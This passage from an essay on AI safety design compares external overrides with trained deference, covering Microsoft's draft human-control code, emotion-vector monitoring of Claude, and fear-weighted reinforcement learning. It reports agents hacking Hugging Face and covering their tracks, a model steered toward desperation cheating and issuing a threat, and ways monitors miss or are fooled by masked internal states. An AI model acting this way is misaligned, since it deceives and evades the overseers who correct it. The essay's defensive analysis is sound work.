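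The requirement that the agent have no other route to action is realistic for a robot with one set of motor cables, but much harder to meet for software agents with network access. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and at times tried to cover their tracks. A gate that checked only the agents' official outputs would not stop actions they took by another route.

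The designers also have to decide in advance what the backup does, without knowing the details of the emergency. If it halts the robot, the robot may burn, and if it sends the robot to the exit, the valve stays open. They also have to decide whether an operator's stop command takes priority over the backup's escape routine.

### Building the priority into the agent

Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, its models may not resist correction or shutdown, and they must fail a task rather than break a rule to complete it. Absolute constraints come first, followed by the policies of the business that deploys the model and then the user's preferences. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%* quotes Microsoft as accepting less generality,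 autonomy or capability for the sake of safety.

On paper, this is a strict order, like the wiring in Brooks's robot, so no amount of pressure from a lower level can outweigh a higher one. But Microsoft intends to apply the code by training models on it, and adjusting a network's parameters doesn't guarantee a strict order. It may produce only a strong tendency that can still be outweighed. The steering experiments on Claude are a reason for doubt, because steering the model towards "desperate" made it cheat much more often, even though Anthropic had trained it to be honest and avoid harm.

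A trained priority and an external override fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use both. A model trained to accept correction should be less likely to try to bypass the override, and the override still works if the training fails in an unusual situation. No evidence yet shows how well Microsoft's version works. The company invited six weeks of public comment on the draft and plans to use a revised version for models from 2027 onward.

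### Monitoring internal states

Monitoring can show people when to intervene, though it doesn't restrict an agent. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest tracking a model's emotion vectors during training and use. A spike in the desperation or panic vector would trigger a closer look at the model's output. Because desperation can arise in many situations, tracking its vector might warn people of misconduct that nobody had thought to look for.

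The same generality will cause false alarms. In one example, the "desperate" vector became active because a long coding session was using up its token budget. In the staged scenario about the executive, it first became active on other people's desperate emails. When a user wanted to increase engagement among young, lower-income people who spent a lot, the "angry" vector became active as the model recognised that the request was harmful. A monitor that treated anger as a warning sign would have flagged the model for recognising this.

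Suppose one session in a thousand involves misconduct, and a monitor catches 90% of those sessions but also flags 2% of the ordinary ones. In 100,000 sessions it raises 90 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are correct. The monitor is accurate enough for selecting sessions for a second check, but too inaccurate for shutting the model down automatically.

Timing is another difficulty, because the vectors don't store a lasting mood. In the staged scenario, activity on the "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided to make a threat. It returned to normal when the model resumed writing ordinary emails, so a check at the end of the session would have found nothing unusual. The monitor therefore has to read the activity continuously and hold back risky actions until a person or another program has reviewed them.

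Emotional expression can be a warning sign, and Sofroniew and colleagues advise against training models to suppress it, because the internal state may remain while the model learns to mask it. They worry that such concealment could spread to other situations. This hasn't been demonstrated, but the mechanism is plausible, since training that rewards calm-sounding text rewards a model for changing its wording whether or not its internal state changes. In some of the steering experiments, the model's reasoning already sounded composed while steering towards "desperate" made it more likely to cheat.

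Training a model to keep the vector's reading low could cause a similar problem, since the network might learn to represent the same situation along a different direction. Developers would do better to keep at least some internal readings out of training, so those readings can still serve as an independent check.

This warning is also relevant to Microsoft's draft, which says models should not claim to have feelings and forbids them to hide their reasoning. A developer could probably satisfy both rules by having a model report that three attempts have failed and that it is considering a shortcut, without calling itself desperate. Such a report would also be more useful to the reader than a claim of desperation.

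Developers could change a state as well as monitor it. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest strengthening "calm", or teaching models not to associate failed tests with desperation. This might reduce cheating, but strengthening "calm" by a fixed amount could have side effects. In their experiments, weakening "nervous" led to more threats, so too little nervousness can also make an agent less hesitant.

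### Fear as a safeguard

The alarm's rising weight has mostly been a problem to contain so far, but Mahajan and colleagues use a rising weight on fear to make an agent safer. In the model they tested with jellyfish, recent surprises raise this weight. Simulated agents using this model were nearly as safe as those with the best constant weight, and they reached their goal in far fewer steps.

They measured safety by the total pain over 1,000 attempts to reach the goal, and efficiency by the total number of steps. To put both measures into one number, they divided each by the worst agent's total and calculated:

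score = 1 / (pain² + steps²)

An agent with half the worst pain and half the worst number of steps scores 2.0, while one with 30% of the worst pain but the full number of steps scores 0.9. The operator of a chemical plant might well prefer the second agent despite its lower score. Mahajan and colleagues recommend the score only as an illustration.

Besides slowing an agent down, caution can reduce its reward and limit what it learns. In one simulated maze, a reward of 0.1 lay to the left and a reward of 1.0 lay to the right, behind painful squares that carried a total penalty of at least 0.5 to cross. Because later rewards counted for less, the right side was only slightly better, and an agent without fear chose both sides about equally often. Agents with a constant weight on fear increasingly settled for the small reward. They also learned less about the large one because they seldom went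 near it. In a maze with three routes, raising the weight on fear to about 0.7 reduced pain, but higher weights could increase both pain and the number of steps.

The rule for changing the weight has gaps that would matter in a real robot. In the simulations, the weight starts at zero, and with the published settings, a first painful surprise of 0.1 raises it only to 0.04. Ten such surprises in a row would raise it only to 0.30. This is too slow for a danger that destroys the robot on first contact, so a designer should start with a high weight and let it fall.

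Predictable harm is also a problem. If a certain corridor always damages the robot by the same amount, the outcome stops being surprising and fear loses its weight. The robot still remembers the damage, but its reward-seeking system can now send it down the corridor if the expected reward outweighs the damage. An intruder could also exploit the rule by making a heat source flicker unpredictably, which would keep fear dominant and the robot away from the valve.

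*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) describes fear of this kind as a soft constraint, which discourages harm without setting a maximum. Engineers who need an explicit limit can have the agent maximise reward while keeping its expected total harm within a set limit. The agent must be able to measure the harm, and the limit applies only to the average. With a limit of 1, an agent could cause no harm in 99 runs and 100 units of harm in the next. Stricter limits also slow down learning about rewards.

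A fear-like bias can help an agent learn faster. In *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026), simulated agents navigating around areas without satellite positioning learned to find their way much sooner, and kept a safer distance from those areas, when they had built-in responses to cues. Mahajan and Seymour describe experiments in which learning early to avoid pain helped a small wheeled robot reach its goals afterwards. The bias seems to help when the signs of danger are reliable and the way to safety also leads towards the goal. The valve robot doesn't meet the second condition, because safety and the valve are in opposite directions.

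Badly chosen settings can even reverse the effect. Mahajan and colleagues had to tune their settings separately for each simulated environment, and claim only that some settings ease the trade-off. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) found that a learning agent could reach its goal only with fear, and still failed at some fear thresholds. The paper warns against using the method in critical infrastructure, because a wrong threshold could make an agent take unexpected risks.

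Fear might make a language-model agent better at recognising danger, or only quicker to assume it. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that emotional steering changes how much evidence a model needs before it reports a hazard in an image, which is called its *decision criterion*. Suppose a model catches 69% of hazards and wrongly flags 31% of safe scenes. Under standard signal detection theory, lowering the criterion could change these figures to 84% and 50%. The model would miss fewer hazards but be no better at telling them from safe scenes.

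For the valve robot, a fear-like weight would work best behind a gate. The weight could make the robot propose fewer dangerous actions, so the backup would take over less often and the robot would get more work done. The 1.5% limit in the earlier example would stay the same however well or badly the weight was tuned.
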